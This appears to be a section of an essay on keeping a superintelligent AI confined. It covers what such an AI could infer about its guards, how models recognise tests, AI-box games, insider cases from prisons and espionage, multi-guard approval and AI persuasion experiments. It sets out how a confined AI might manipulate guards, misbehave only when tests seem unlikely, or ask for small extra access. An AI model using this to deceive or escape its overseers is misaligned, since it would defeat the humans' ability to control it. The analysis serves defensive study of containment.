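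Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects whose makers would want them colourful, such as a fairy-tale book, than to objects like an instruction manual. On average, individual blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group and at 0.50 with GPT-4's. For individual sighted people, the figures were 0.72 and 0.50. Text alone therefore let GPT-4 match people's estimates to a fair degree, but it agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. It also gave an extremely high number of colours for scrapbooking tape.

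GPT-4 did better than blind people on arbitrary facts about color. Hauptman and colleagues report that it gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, presumably because somebody had written these colors down and it remembers text far better than any person. Its explanation of the color it gave for an instruction manual began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. It got that phrase, like the facts, from sighted people's writing, so a model's own account of how it knows something is poor evidence of how it actually knows it.

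### How closely models match people's concepts

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, including how good or bad a word's meaning is, how exciting it is, and how much control it makes people feel. Six measured how far people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys with 829 and 3,500 participants.

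The test was whether a model's ratings resembled one person's ratings as closely as another person's did. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google. Each entry in the table gives the number of comparisons in which a model came as close as a person.

| Scales | GPT-4 | The other three models | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 | 16 of 28 |
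| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 20 |

The models did best on the scales that matter most for influencing people. On good versus bad and on excitement, all four agreed with individual people more closely than those people agreed with each other. This can happen because people's answers scatter around an average, and an answer near the average is usually closer to any one person's answer than a random other person's is. The instructions also asked the models how exciting "human beings think" each word is, so the task tested the ability premise 3 requires, which is predicting people's reactions. But a system that predicts the average reaction very well may still be completely unable to predict how one guard differs from it.

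Learning from images seems to help. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that how closely each scale was related to vision in the human ratings accounted for 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. Touch improved along with sight, perhaps because people can often handle the things they see. For Gemini, which had trained on images, and PaLM, which had not, the figure was only 26%. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so comparing the finished models can't isolate the effect of the images.

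All four models are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on two kinds of task, with very different results. In one, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as emotion, morality and taste or smell. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. Because people differ among themselves, the highest correlation that could be expected was about 0.87. Larger models did better.

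In the other, more open task, the models listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier study. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories (senses and movement, feelings, social matters, and mere word association) and compared how often people and models used each category for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Larger models did no better. The leading models produced more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

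The ratings are probably a better guide to a model's ability to manipulate people than the open task. A persuader doesn't have to think of feelings spontaneously, because it can ask itself what the listener is likely to feel, and the models answered direct questions like this fairly well. Still, a system that tends not to bring up feelings unprompted, as in the open task, might miss a change in a guard's mood during a conversation. The study didn't test conversations with guards.

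### Facts that nobody stated

Text can also reveal facts that it never states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a language model on distances between known cities and one city that the training examples never named. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning or having the distances in its prompt.

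A distance from Madrid puts the unknown city somewhere on a circle around Madrid. A distance from Berlin gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a distance from Rome usually shows which one is the city. The distances were scattered over many training examples rather than given to the model as a single problem, and training combined them. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function.

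Treutlein and colleagues asked whether developers could keep a model from learning something dangerous by deleting it from the training data. Deleting explicit statements may not be enough if hints remain. For example, if a developer removes every mention of the building where a confined AI will run but leaves in the delivery times from six nearby warehouses, the AI might still be able to infer the building's location.

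Still, the model could name Paris only because it already had a map of the world's cities to match the distances to. If a secret building appeared in no text, the distances would give the AI the building's position, but not its name or anything about who works there.

Later work extended this from cities to the models themselves. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that models could describe their own tendencies, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without being trained to describe them.

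People leave hints about themselves in the same way. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could work out personal attributes from what people had written, on a scale that had not been possible before. This doesn't require a leak or a file on the person. Someone who writes that an answer can wait until after the school run, and that the clocks have just gone back, probably has a young child, lives in Britain or Ireland, and is writing in late October or early November. Removing names would not prevent these inferences. Staab and colleagues found that neither the usual tools for anonymising text nor the training meant to make models behave well protected the writers.

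### Recognising a test

A confined AI would also need to understand its own situation, above all whether an apparent chance to escape is real. Today's equivalent of the telltale quirks that worried Chalmers is a test that an AI could recognize as one.

Models can already sometimes tell that they are being tested. During an information-retrieval task, Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, remarked without prompting that somebody might be testing it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* mentions this case and a later one, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often worked out the purpose of a test of its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting tests, and that this ability grows with model size according to a power law, a regular mathematical relationship. If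 this trend continues, it will be harder to test stronger models without their noticing.

Models still make many mistakes when telling tests from real use, or at least their internal signal for the difference is noisy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple detectors on the internal states of six models to distinguish test prompts from real ones. All six detectors scored above 0.7 on AUROC, the chance that a detector will rate a random test prompt as more likely to be a test than a random real prompt. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

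A detector that scored exactly 0.7 would make many errors. If its readings for test prompts and real prompts follow bell curves of equal width, it can correctly classify at most about 65% of an even mixture of the two. Some of the six models may have done much better than this minimum. But a model does not necessarily act on a distinction that researchers can find in its internal states.

How much such a detector would help a confined AI depends heavily on how often people test it. Suppose it classifies 65% of test prompts and 65% of real prompts correctly. If half of all conversations are tests, a conversation that looks real still has a 35% chance of being a test. If only one conversation in 100 is a test, the chance is about half a percent. An AI trying to avoid being caught would therefore run a much greater risk by misbehaving in the first case. Guards can increase its uncertainty by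 running more tests, even when they can't make the tests perfectly realistic. A long conversation would favour the AI, since it offers more clues than a single prompt.

### What a manipulator needs to know

Someone who wants to manipulate a guard can use knowledge of how people generally think and feel, what this guard is like, and what is happening around the guard.

*General human psychology* is plentiful in text, and the ratings that Xu and colleagues collected suggest that even old models had learned its emotional side quite well. They mostly lacked knowledge of sensations and movements, such as smelling a rose or bending at the waist, which a message to a guard rarely requires. A superintelligence would presumably start with a better grasp of people in general than any of these models.

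Unless *the particular guard* is well known or has posted a lot online, the training text contains nothing about this person, and the AI has to learn about them by interacting with them. Telling one employee from 200 others takes only about eight bits of information. A typed question carries far more than that, though most of it concerns the question's subject. To identify the employee, the AI also needs something to compare the clues with, such as a staff list. Learning what the employee is ashamed of or hopes for takes more than a list, and might require many conversations, though a single remark about a sick child might be enough.

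The AI's databases could shorten this. In the locked room with the thermometer, the maintenance logs may name the people who work there at night, and one of the medical records may be the guard's own. Whoever chose the databases for the AI's work probably didn't consider what it could learn from them about its guard.

*Current local facts* include who is on duty, whether the other guard has gone home and whether anyone has locked the door. An AI can't work these out by reasoning alone, just as it couldn't work out that bananas are yellow. It can learn the colour of bananas from its training data because thousands of people have written about it, but that data doesn't include tonight's rota. The AI can guess that most buildings are emptier at three in the morning, but it needs an input channel that carries the information, such as a microphone in the room, to know whether this one is. The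 text screen might also reveal a little, since a change in spelling or in the time between replies could show that someone else has sat down.

Local facts matter most when an AI lies about the present. If it falsely reports a fire in the next room, it needs to know whether the guard can see into that room. Other approaches don't depend on local facts. For example, an offer to work on a cure for the guard's child would be just as attractive no matter who was in the corridor.

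Manipulation in confinement therefore depends most on knowledge of the particular guard. General psychology is just as necessary, but an AI trained on human text already knows it. Fraudsters who send the same email to a million strangers need only general psychology, because they can succeed even if they fail with nearly all of them. A confined AI may have only one guard, or a handful, and a clumsy attempt could end the conversation for good. Experiments can measure how much a message gains from being tailored to its reader, and "How persuasive are AI systems in conversation?" reports the results.

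An AI that can ask questions will learn about its guard faster. Staab and colleagues also looked at chatbots that try to draw out personal information with seemingly harmless questions, such as asking about someone's weekend. An oracle that may only reply "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can't ask such questions, so it has to wait for whatever the guard lets slip.

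## Have guards been talked into releasing someone before?

Premise 4 requires only that one person give the AI something useful because of what it says. Nobody can test that on a superintelligence, but since 2002 people have tried it on each other in a game where one player types as a confined AI and the other as its guard. Prisoners and intelligence officers have been trying to manipulate real guards for much longer.

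### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky started the game in reply to people who told him they could keep an AI sealed up and refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and to pay the guard $10 if the guard didn't release him. Nathan Russell accepted in March 2002 and released him. David McFadzean did the same that July, with $20 at stake.

Those two games had almost no rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote a full set, which later players have used or adapted:

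- The guard must keep talking to the AI until the agreed time is up, and may not wander off or set up the AI's destruction in advance.
- The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the fiction, but may not offer or threaten anything real.
- The guard must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the guard into typing the words doesn't count.
- The guard may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
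- There is only one guard, who has both the power and the right to release the AI.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Under the game's rules, the AI player decides how any test turns out. If the guard demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is," and the cure counts as real in the game. If the guard wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

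In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted to refute people who could not imagine any words that would persuade them. One release is enough to refute such a person, regardless of how often guards in general give way. He kept the transcripts secret because, he wrote, people who read them would say that they wouldn't have been convinced.

People who were merely curious then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three of them. Carl Shulman released him, but Russell Wallace and a player called D. Alex did not. Yudkowsky then stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started losing. His record was three releases in five games. The five guards weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would be consistent with a true release rate anywhere from about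 15% to 95%.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites these games as evidence that even a human can argue his way out. It gives the guard's reward as $10, but the stakes were not that low in all five games. The two guards who refused to release Yudkowsky stood to lose thousands of dollars. Shulman also played for high stakes, but he had decided beforehand to ignore the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. Afterwards he still favoured confinement where it makes sense, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive outside the game for winning. He may be right, though the evidence is only three games.

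Other players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage reported winning once as the AI and once as the guard, but still advised guards that they should win by default. Tuxedage lost the next two games as the AI and eventually had three wins and three losses in that role.

The two guards who won those games had put the AI player's chances at 2% and less than 1%, while Tuxedage had put them at 90% and 85%. Both guards said afterwards that they had nearly given in, and they thought Tuxedage would beat most people. One had read Tuxedage's earlier reports closely and thought this was probably why the AI player lost. A real project could also brief its guards on previous attempts, though the secrecy rule makes this harder for players.

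*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* describes a 2015 game in which its author, pinkgothic, played the AI and was released by a guard who had given the AI a 0% chance of success. The players had agreed that the AI would lose after two and a half hours, but the guard forgot to check the clock and gave in two minutes past the limit. They later published most of the transcript and reconstructed the rest from memory, because the guard's computer had restarted partway through. A third person reviewed the transcript and accepted the win. Her one reservation was that the players' agreed backstory, in which competent people built the AI, might have made the guard more trusting.

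The guard in a later game, datawitch, was just as confident. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch (2024) describes being so sure of winning that playing seemed a waste of time. A housemate called Ra played the AI, and no money was at stake. After about four hours, datawitch typed the words that released the AI.

### How much the games prove

Most of the guards were already interested in AI risk, and several knew the AI player, so they were not representative of the public or of professional guards. Some may have wanted the AI to win so that others would take the danger seriously. Because most of the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't rule out that a guard gave in for that reason, or that the AI player broke the rules by paying the guard.

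Outright collusion is not very plausible. If Yudkowsky had been arranging his wins, he probably wouldn't have gone on to lose twice with thousands of dollars at stake. Third parties have also read the logs of at least two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players followed the rules. But confirming that a game was genuine doesn't show whether the same arguments would have worked on a guard who believed the danger was real. One commenter on datawitch's account suggested, as a compromise, that a trusted person read the log and answer a few specific questions, such as whether the guard gave in to publicise AI safety.

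Nobody knows how many games have gone unreported. Another commenter there, who had won as a guard, wondered how many other guards had won and said nothing. A different commenter said they had easily won as a guard against a friend in about 2015. Players have published some accounts of guards holding out, including *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, but two hours of refusal makes a dull story, and the surprising releases have attracted far more attention.

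Two commenters on datawitch's account who doubted the results each offered to play the guard and bet $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000. An AI player with a better than 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%, would profit on average. One person replied that they didn't want to compete because they expected to lose.

No version of the game reproduces the strong motives a real guard would have both to release the AI and to refuse. The usual complaint is that the stakes are too low, because a guard in the game loses almost nothing by giving in, whereas releasing a dangerous AI could be catastrophic. The game also lacks real temptations, such as the prospect that the AI would cure the guard's child of cancer. Adding a bet gives the guard only a reason to refuse, so a guard who has come to believe that releasing the AI would be right will still hold out to keep the money.

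The situation also favours the AI in ways that a sensible project would avoid. *The AI box box* points out that the AI starts one step from release and has to persuade one isolated person to take one action. A real guard could end the conversation, ask a colleague, run a test whose result the AI can't choose, or wait before deciding. Waiting might matter a great deal. The guard whom Tuxedage persuaded in 2013 later said that they had thought it over and no longer stood by the decision, although they had stayed persuaded for quite a while. If the guard had been required to wait a few days between deciding to release the AI and doing it, they might never have released it.

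In other ways the game is very hard for the AI player, who is only human, usually has a few hours, and can't make real bribes or threats. A real AI might have months to talk to the same guard. It might also know much more about the guard than a stranger in a chat channel does, although in datawitch's case the AI player already knew the guard well. datawitch took human players' wins under these handicaps as weak evidence that a superintelligence could persuade a guard to release it.

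The game also counts some outcomes as wins for the guard that would be disasters in reality. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a guard who kept delaying by citing procedure and people who had to approve things. After two hours and 20 minutes, the AI had not got out, but it had obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones, and permission to release nanobots of its own design into the atmosphere. This is a win for the guard under Yudkowsky's rules because the guard never voluntarily set the AI free, but it would be a win for the captive in Vinge's version of the argument, where the captive frees itself through useful advice.

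So the games refute the claim that any sensible person can just keep saying no. Several players were sure of this beforehand and still said yes. The games don't show how often a trained guard would say yes, and they provide little evidence about a system in which no single guard has the power to release the AI.

### A language model in the AI's place

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) describe the closest thing to an AI-box experiment with a language model as the AI. They recruited 120 people online and had them make four decisions, each after a conversation with an AI. In two of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as promoting the weaker of two job candidates or an investment fund that paid the broker well and the customer badly. In the other two it was honest, so that participants wouldn't learn to expect manipulation.

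One scenario resembles confinement. The participant was setting up a website with a coding agent whose hidden goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory, far more access than the job required.

Across the four scenarios, the AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time. This AI was Gemini 3 Flash, a model built for speed and not among the most capable of its time. Half of the participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden could not block anything or see the first AI's reasoning. With a warden, the success rate fell to 30.4% overall. In the file-access scenario, it fell by 39 percentage points.

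The 65.4% result shows that a fairly ordinary model can pursue a hidden goal through a conversation of about ten turns and usually achieve it, when the other person has no particular reason to suspect the model. It is not an estimate of how often guards would give in, because none of these participants had a guard's duty to refuse. Someone who wants a website and has no instructions about file permissions may grant access because it is convenient, and some participants would presumably have chosen the weaker candidate or the bad fund without any pressure.

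But the warden sometimes mistook honest advice for manipulation, and honest AIs got the right decision from participants 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In the file-access scenario, this was less harmful than the figure suggests, because warned participants often offered the honest agent specific files or pasted in the text it needed instead of refusing outright.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated interactions in which another language model took the human's place. The AI achieved its hidden goal in 34.7% of cases without a warden and 12.3% with one. These rates were lower than those with people, although the simulations covered 14 scenarios and people faced only four of them. "How persuasive are AI systems in conversation?" covers experiments that measure changes in people's opinions.

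### Two prisons

Real prisoners can do much of what the rules of the game forbid. They can pay or threaten people, form relationships with them over years, and look for the most approachable person among hundreds of staff.

On the morning of 6 June 2015, officers at Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, found that two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, had escaped. The men had cut through the backs of their cells, worked their way through the tunnels under the prison, and climbed out of a manhole in the street. Police shot Matt dead three weeks later and captured Sweat two days after that.

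The New York State Inspector General's 2016 report describes how the two prisoners got their tools. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop, had become close to both men. She began with small favours, then smuggled in hacksaw blades and other tools, some hidden in frozen hamburger meat. She also agreed to drive the getaway car, but didn't come on the night of the escape. She told investigators that she had enjoyed the men's attention and the thought of a different life.

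Gene Palmer, a correction officer, carried the meat to Matt without putting it through the metal detector. He had been doing Matt favours for some time, and Matt had given him paintings and information about other prisoners. Palmer said he did not know about the tools, and nobody showed that he did.

The prison had weak points besides Mitchell and Palmer. Officers at the gate routinely failed to search employees' bags. Officers on the cell block skipped the night counts that would have revealed Sweat's absence during the months he worked in the tunnels. The prison had also looked into a complaint about Mitchell's relationship with Sweat but left her in her job. Because habit and mutual trust had made the staff lax, Matt and Sweat needed to persuade only two people, and only one of them knew she was helping with an escape.

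Guards can also give prisoners power inside a jail without releasing them, as happened at the Baltimore City Detention Center. In April 2013, a federal indictment charged 25 people, including 13 correctional officers, with helping a gang called the Black Guerilla Family run a smuggling business there. By November prosecutors had charged 44 people, including 27 officers, and courts eventually convicted 40 of the 44. Tavon White, who led the gang in the jail while awaiting trial for attempted murder, called the place "my jail" in a phone call that investigators recorded. Officers brought in drugs and mobile phones for him and shared in the profits, and four of them became pregnant by him.

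The guards would have passed a test that measured only whether they let White out. Yet he had money, communications and a good deal of authority over the people who were supposed to be confining him. Similarly, a confined AI might have little reason to ask to be let out if it could get its guards to bring it data, run its programs and pass on its messages.

These prisoners also had advantages that an AI on a text screen would lack. They were physically present, they could have sexual relationships with staff, and White could draw on a gang with members outside. But they were ordinary men with no special insight into psychology, and the guards' training had warned them about manipulation by prisoners.

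### Americans who spied

Espionage provides more cases, and some information about why people gave way. An *insider* is someone an organisation trusts with access to something valuable or dangerous. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), Katherine Herbig, a researcher at the US Defense Department's centre for personnel security, studied 209 known cases of Americans spying against their own country since 1947.

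Many had more than one motive. Money was the most common over the whole period, especially among those who started in the 1980s. Among those who started after 1990, divided loyalties, which include ideology as well as allegiance to another country, were more important than money. Anger at an employer was also a frequent motive. Coercion and personal attachment, such as wanting to please a lover or a relative, were the main motive much less often.

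Herbig's earlier study, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), found that two-thirds of the Americans who had begun spying since 1990 had volunteered rather than been recruited, and that four-fifths received no payment.

Some insiders volunteer to help the other side because of a grievance or conviction they already have. An AI would have to do very little to win over an employee who already thought confining it was cruel, or that the company was hiding a cure for cancer. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He published his conversations with it, and Google dismissed him. LaMDA was much weaker than today's models, and there is no good reason to think it was trying to recruit anyone.

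### Why none of this gives a rate

We can't use these cases to estimate what fraction of attempts on guards succeed, because they are almost all successes that somebody later discovered. If a prisoner hints at a favour and the officer changes the subject, there is usually no record of it. The same is true when an intelligence officer buys an engineer a few lunches and then gives up. Suppose investigators find one corrupt officer in a prison. They would have the same case file whether prisoners had tried five officers, for a success rate of 20%, or 200, for a success rate of 0.5%.

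The record of successes is incomplete too. Herbig could study only spies whose cases became public, and the best ones may never have been caught. Prison staff who smuggle phones for years undetected are also missing from the figures. These undiscovered successes make the success rate look too low, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out the unrecorded failures that make it look too high.

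The same problem affects the figures on motives. Suppose foreign services offered money to 1,000 people and 100 accepted, then tried to coerce five others and four complied. Money would account for 96% of the resulting spies, even though coercion succeeded at eight times the rate. Few of the known American spies in Herbig's cases were coerced, but we can't tell from this how often coercion works on the people who face it.

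A commenter on datawitch's account roughly attempted the missing comparison, arguing that prisoners and prison staff play the AI-box game a million times a day and the prisoners nearly always lose. This is a fair point against the view that guards are helpless. But most of those daily contacts involve no attempt to get anything. Escapes are also a poor measure of how often staff give way, because by that measure the guards at Baltimore's jail would have won millions of times.

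### Requiring several guards to agree

Even if individual guards are unreliable, a project could require several to approve any release. Systems that protect nuclear weapons use a similar rule. On his 2002 page, Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee of guards but left it to others to try them.

Suppose that each guard gives way to a given attempt with probability *p*, and that the guards' decisions are independent, which means that knowing how one guard responded wouldn't help anyone predict the others. Then *n* guards all give way with probability *pⁿ*. Over *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

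1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| Guards who must all agree | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 9% | 99% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.03% |

Three guards look very safe against one attempt but quite unsafe against 50, and the AI would reach an even chance of success after about 26. Going from three guards to five helps far more than it appears to from the second column alone. All of this assumes that every guard must agree to release the AI. If any one guard can release it, adding guards makes things worse, and going from one guard to three raises the chance of success in a single attempt from 30% to about 66%.

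Real guards are not independent, which mostly helps the AI within a single attempt. They probably work for the same employer, had the same training and hold similar views about AI, so an argument that persuades one of them is more likely than average to persuade the next. Suppose that a quarter of attempts are strong, and that each guard gives way to a strong attempt with probability 0.9 and to a weak one with probability 0.1. Each guard still gives way 30% of the time on average, but all three give way in about 18% of attempts (0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³), nearly seven times the 2.7% for independent guards.

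Guards also influence each other. Once two have agreed, the third faces pressure from colleagues as well as from the AI. Each may check less carefully because the others are checking too. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that extra guards at nuclear sites can reduce security for similar reasons. At Clinton, several layers of searches and counts failed together because the staff shared relaxed habits.

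A guard who refuses and reports the attempt may put all the others on alert. A project can encourage this by choosing guards with different backgrounds, having each decide on a request before they discuss it, and rewarding those who report something odd. The warden in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues was a partial example. It read the same messages as the participant but didn't have the same stake in the decision, and it more than halved the manipulator's success even though it had no veto.

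Much of the dependence between attempts, by contrast, works against the AI. If guards differ in character, a trio that has refused 20 times is probably stubborn, and its 21st refusal is more likely than its first was. In an extreme case, 2.7% of trios would agree to any request and the rest would never agree. One attempt on a random trio would still succeed 2.7% of the time, but so would fifty attempts on the same trio, instead of 75%.

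A failed attempt can also be the AI's last, because somebody may recognise the manipulation and shut it down. If each failed attempt to persuade three independent guards carries a 10% chance of this, the AI's chance of succeeding at some point in 50 attempts falls from 75% to about 22%. If that chance is 50%, the AI's chance of success falls to about 5%. An AI that expected its guards to shut it down after a failure might judge a 1% chance of success not worth taking, though one that expected them to shut it down anyway would have nothing to lose by trying. So the familiar argument that a 1% chance of talking a guard round limits security to 99%, however good the other precautions are, applies only if the AI makes the attempt.

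Later attempts could be more dangerous because the AI may learn from each refusal, unless its guards restore it to its original state afterwards. Guards may also get tired, get used to being asked, or be replaced by someone easier to persuade. A system that runs for ten years will have many guards, so even three stubborn ones offer protection only until the staff changes.

Whether guards recognise a failed attempt depends on what the AI asks for. A request for release is obvious, but a request for another database, a longer run or a file from someone's desk looks like ordinary work, and the AI loses nothing if guards refuse it. Such a request also probably wouldn't go to three people for approval. Palmer needed nobody's agreement to carry a package of meat down a corridor, so a rule requiring three officers to approve a prisoner's release wouldn't have stopped him. For a confined AI, the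 rule would have to cover every new input channel, output channel and piece of equipment, including those that seem too trivial to need three people's approval.

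## How persuasive are AI systems in conversation?

Experiments, unlike the records of prisons and spy agencies, can give a success rate because researchers count every participant, including those who aren't persuaded. In a typical experiment, an AI discusses a political issue by text with someone who has signed up for paid online surveys.

Researchers usually report a *percentage-point effect*, which is how far a conversation moves average agreement on a 0–100 scale, compared with a neutral conversation. If people who discussed a policy with an AI end up at 63 on average, and similar people who chatted about recycling end up at 50, the effect is 13 points. The same effect could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot.

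### A contest with debaters and canvassers

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans in advance. Many of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

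In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals. Software then connected the participant to either an AI or a human persuader without revealing which. They took turns writing messages, typically for about 14 minutes, and then the participant rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

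The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey-takers to debating champions. One group consisted of the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

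| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best lay people from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was therefore about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. None of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments did as well as the AI. The best of them, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, and 24–34% did after talking to the different groups of people.

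Forty-three debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect after coaching was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They still trailed the AI in that experiment by 4.1 points.

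The AI's lead was smaller with people who already knew a lot about the issue (5.4 points) than with those who knew less (7.0). A guard should know more about the case for confinement than most voters know about any policy. If the same pattern holds for guards, that knowledge would help only a little.

Some features of the contest may have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a friend or family doctor might have done better. This matters for someone guarding an AI, who can also talk to colleagues they know.

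The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

The fading of a persuasive effect protects a project only if the guard decides late or the decision can be reversed. A guard who connects a cable at the end of a conversation acts when the effect is strongest. A compulsory wait would help more, but nobody re-tested these participants after a day or a week, so the experiment doesn't show how long the wait should be. An AI that talks to the same guard every morning could also renew the effect before it faded. We don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations build on each other.

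### The number of claims

In the first two experiments, the AI's average message was 294 words long and appeared in under a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. This let the AI fit about 37 checkable factual claims into a conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

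UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a smaller study with a similar imbalance in length, in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Counting only the accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than counting all of them. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

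In an earlier and even larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with language models that used one of eight persuasive strategies. The UK AI Security Institute says the study covered 19 models and 707 positions on issues. The more persuasive a model was, the less accurate its information tended to be, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

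It is less clear why more claims should persuade people better, because the data fit three explanations. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness either. Coaching raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. With so few claims, they still had about 70% of the AI's effect. Perhaps they chose better claims, or persuaded partly by other means.

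### Slowing the AI down

The AI's lead over the debaters seemed to depend on how much it wrote, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI persuaders limited to the debaters' pace and length, about 92 seconds and 51 words per message. In practice, the restricted AI averaged 55 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Checkable claims per conversation | Gap to unrestricted AI (points) |
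|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4 to 5 | 4.1 |

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters. Participants rated its arguments weaker and felt they learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much, and they found it more human.

A project could quite easily impose a word limit and a delay on a confined AI's messages. The experiment suggests that these limits would remove the AI's measured advantage over expert human persuaders, but the AI would still be persuasive. The restricted AI moved opinions by nearly 10 points, about 70% of what the unrestricted AI achieved, using less than a fifth as many words per message. Even with these limits, a guard would face an AI about as persuasive as a champion debater with many hours of practice.

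The limit also makes it more practical to check every claim, whatever its effect on persuasion scores. If a guard needs three minutes per claim, checking 37 claims takes nearly two hours. Checking 12 takes 36 minutes, which a project could realistically require.

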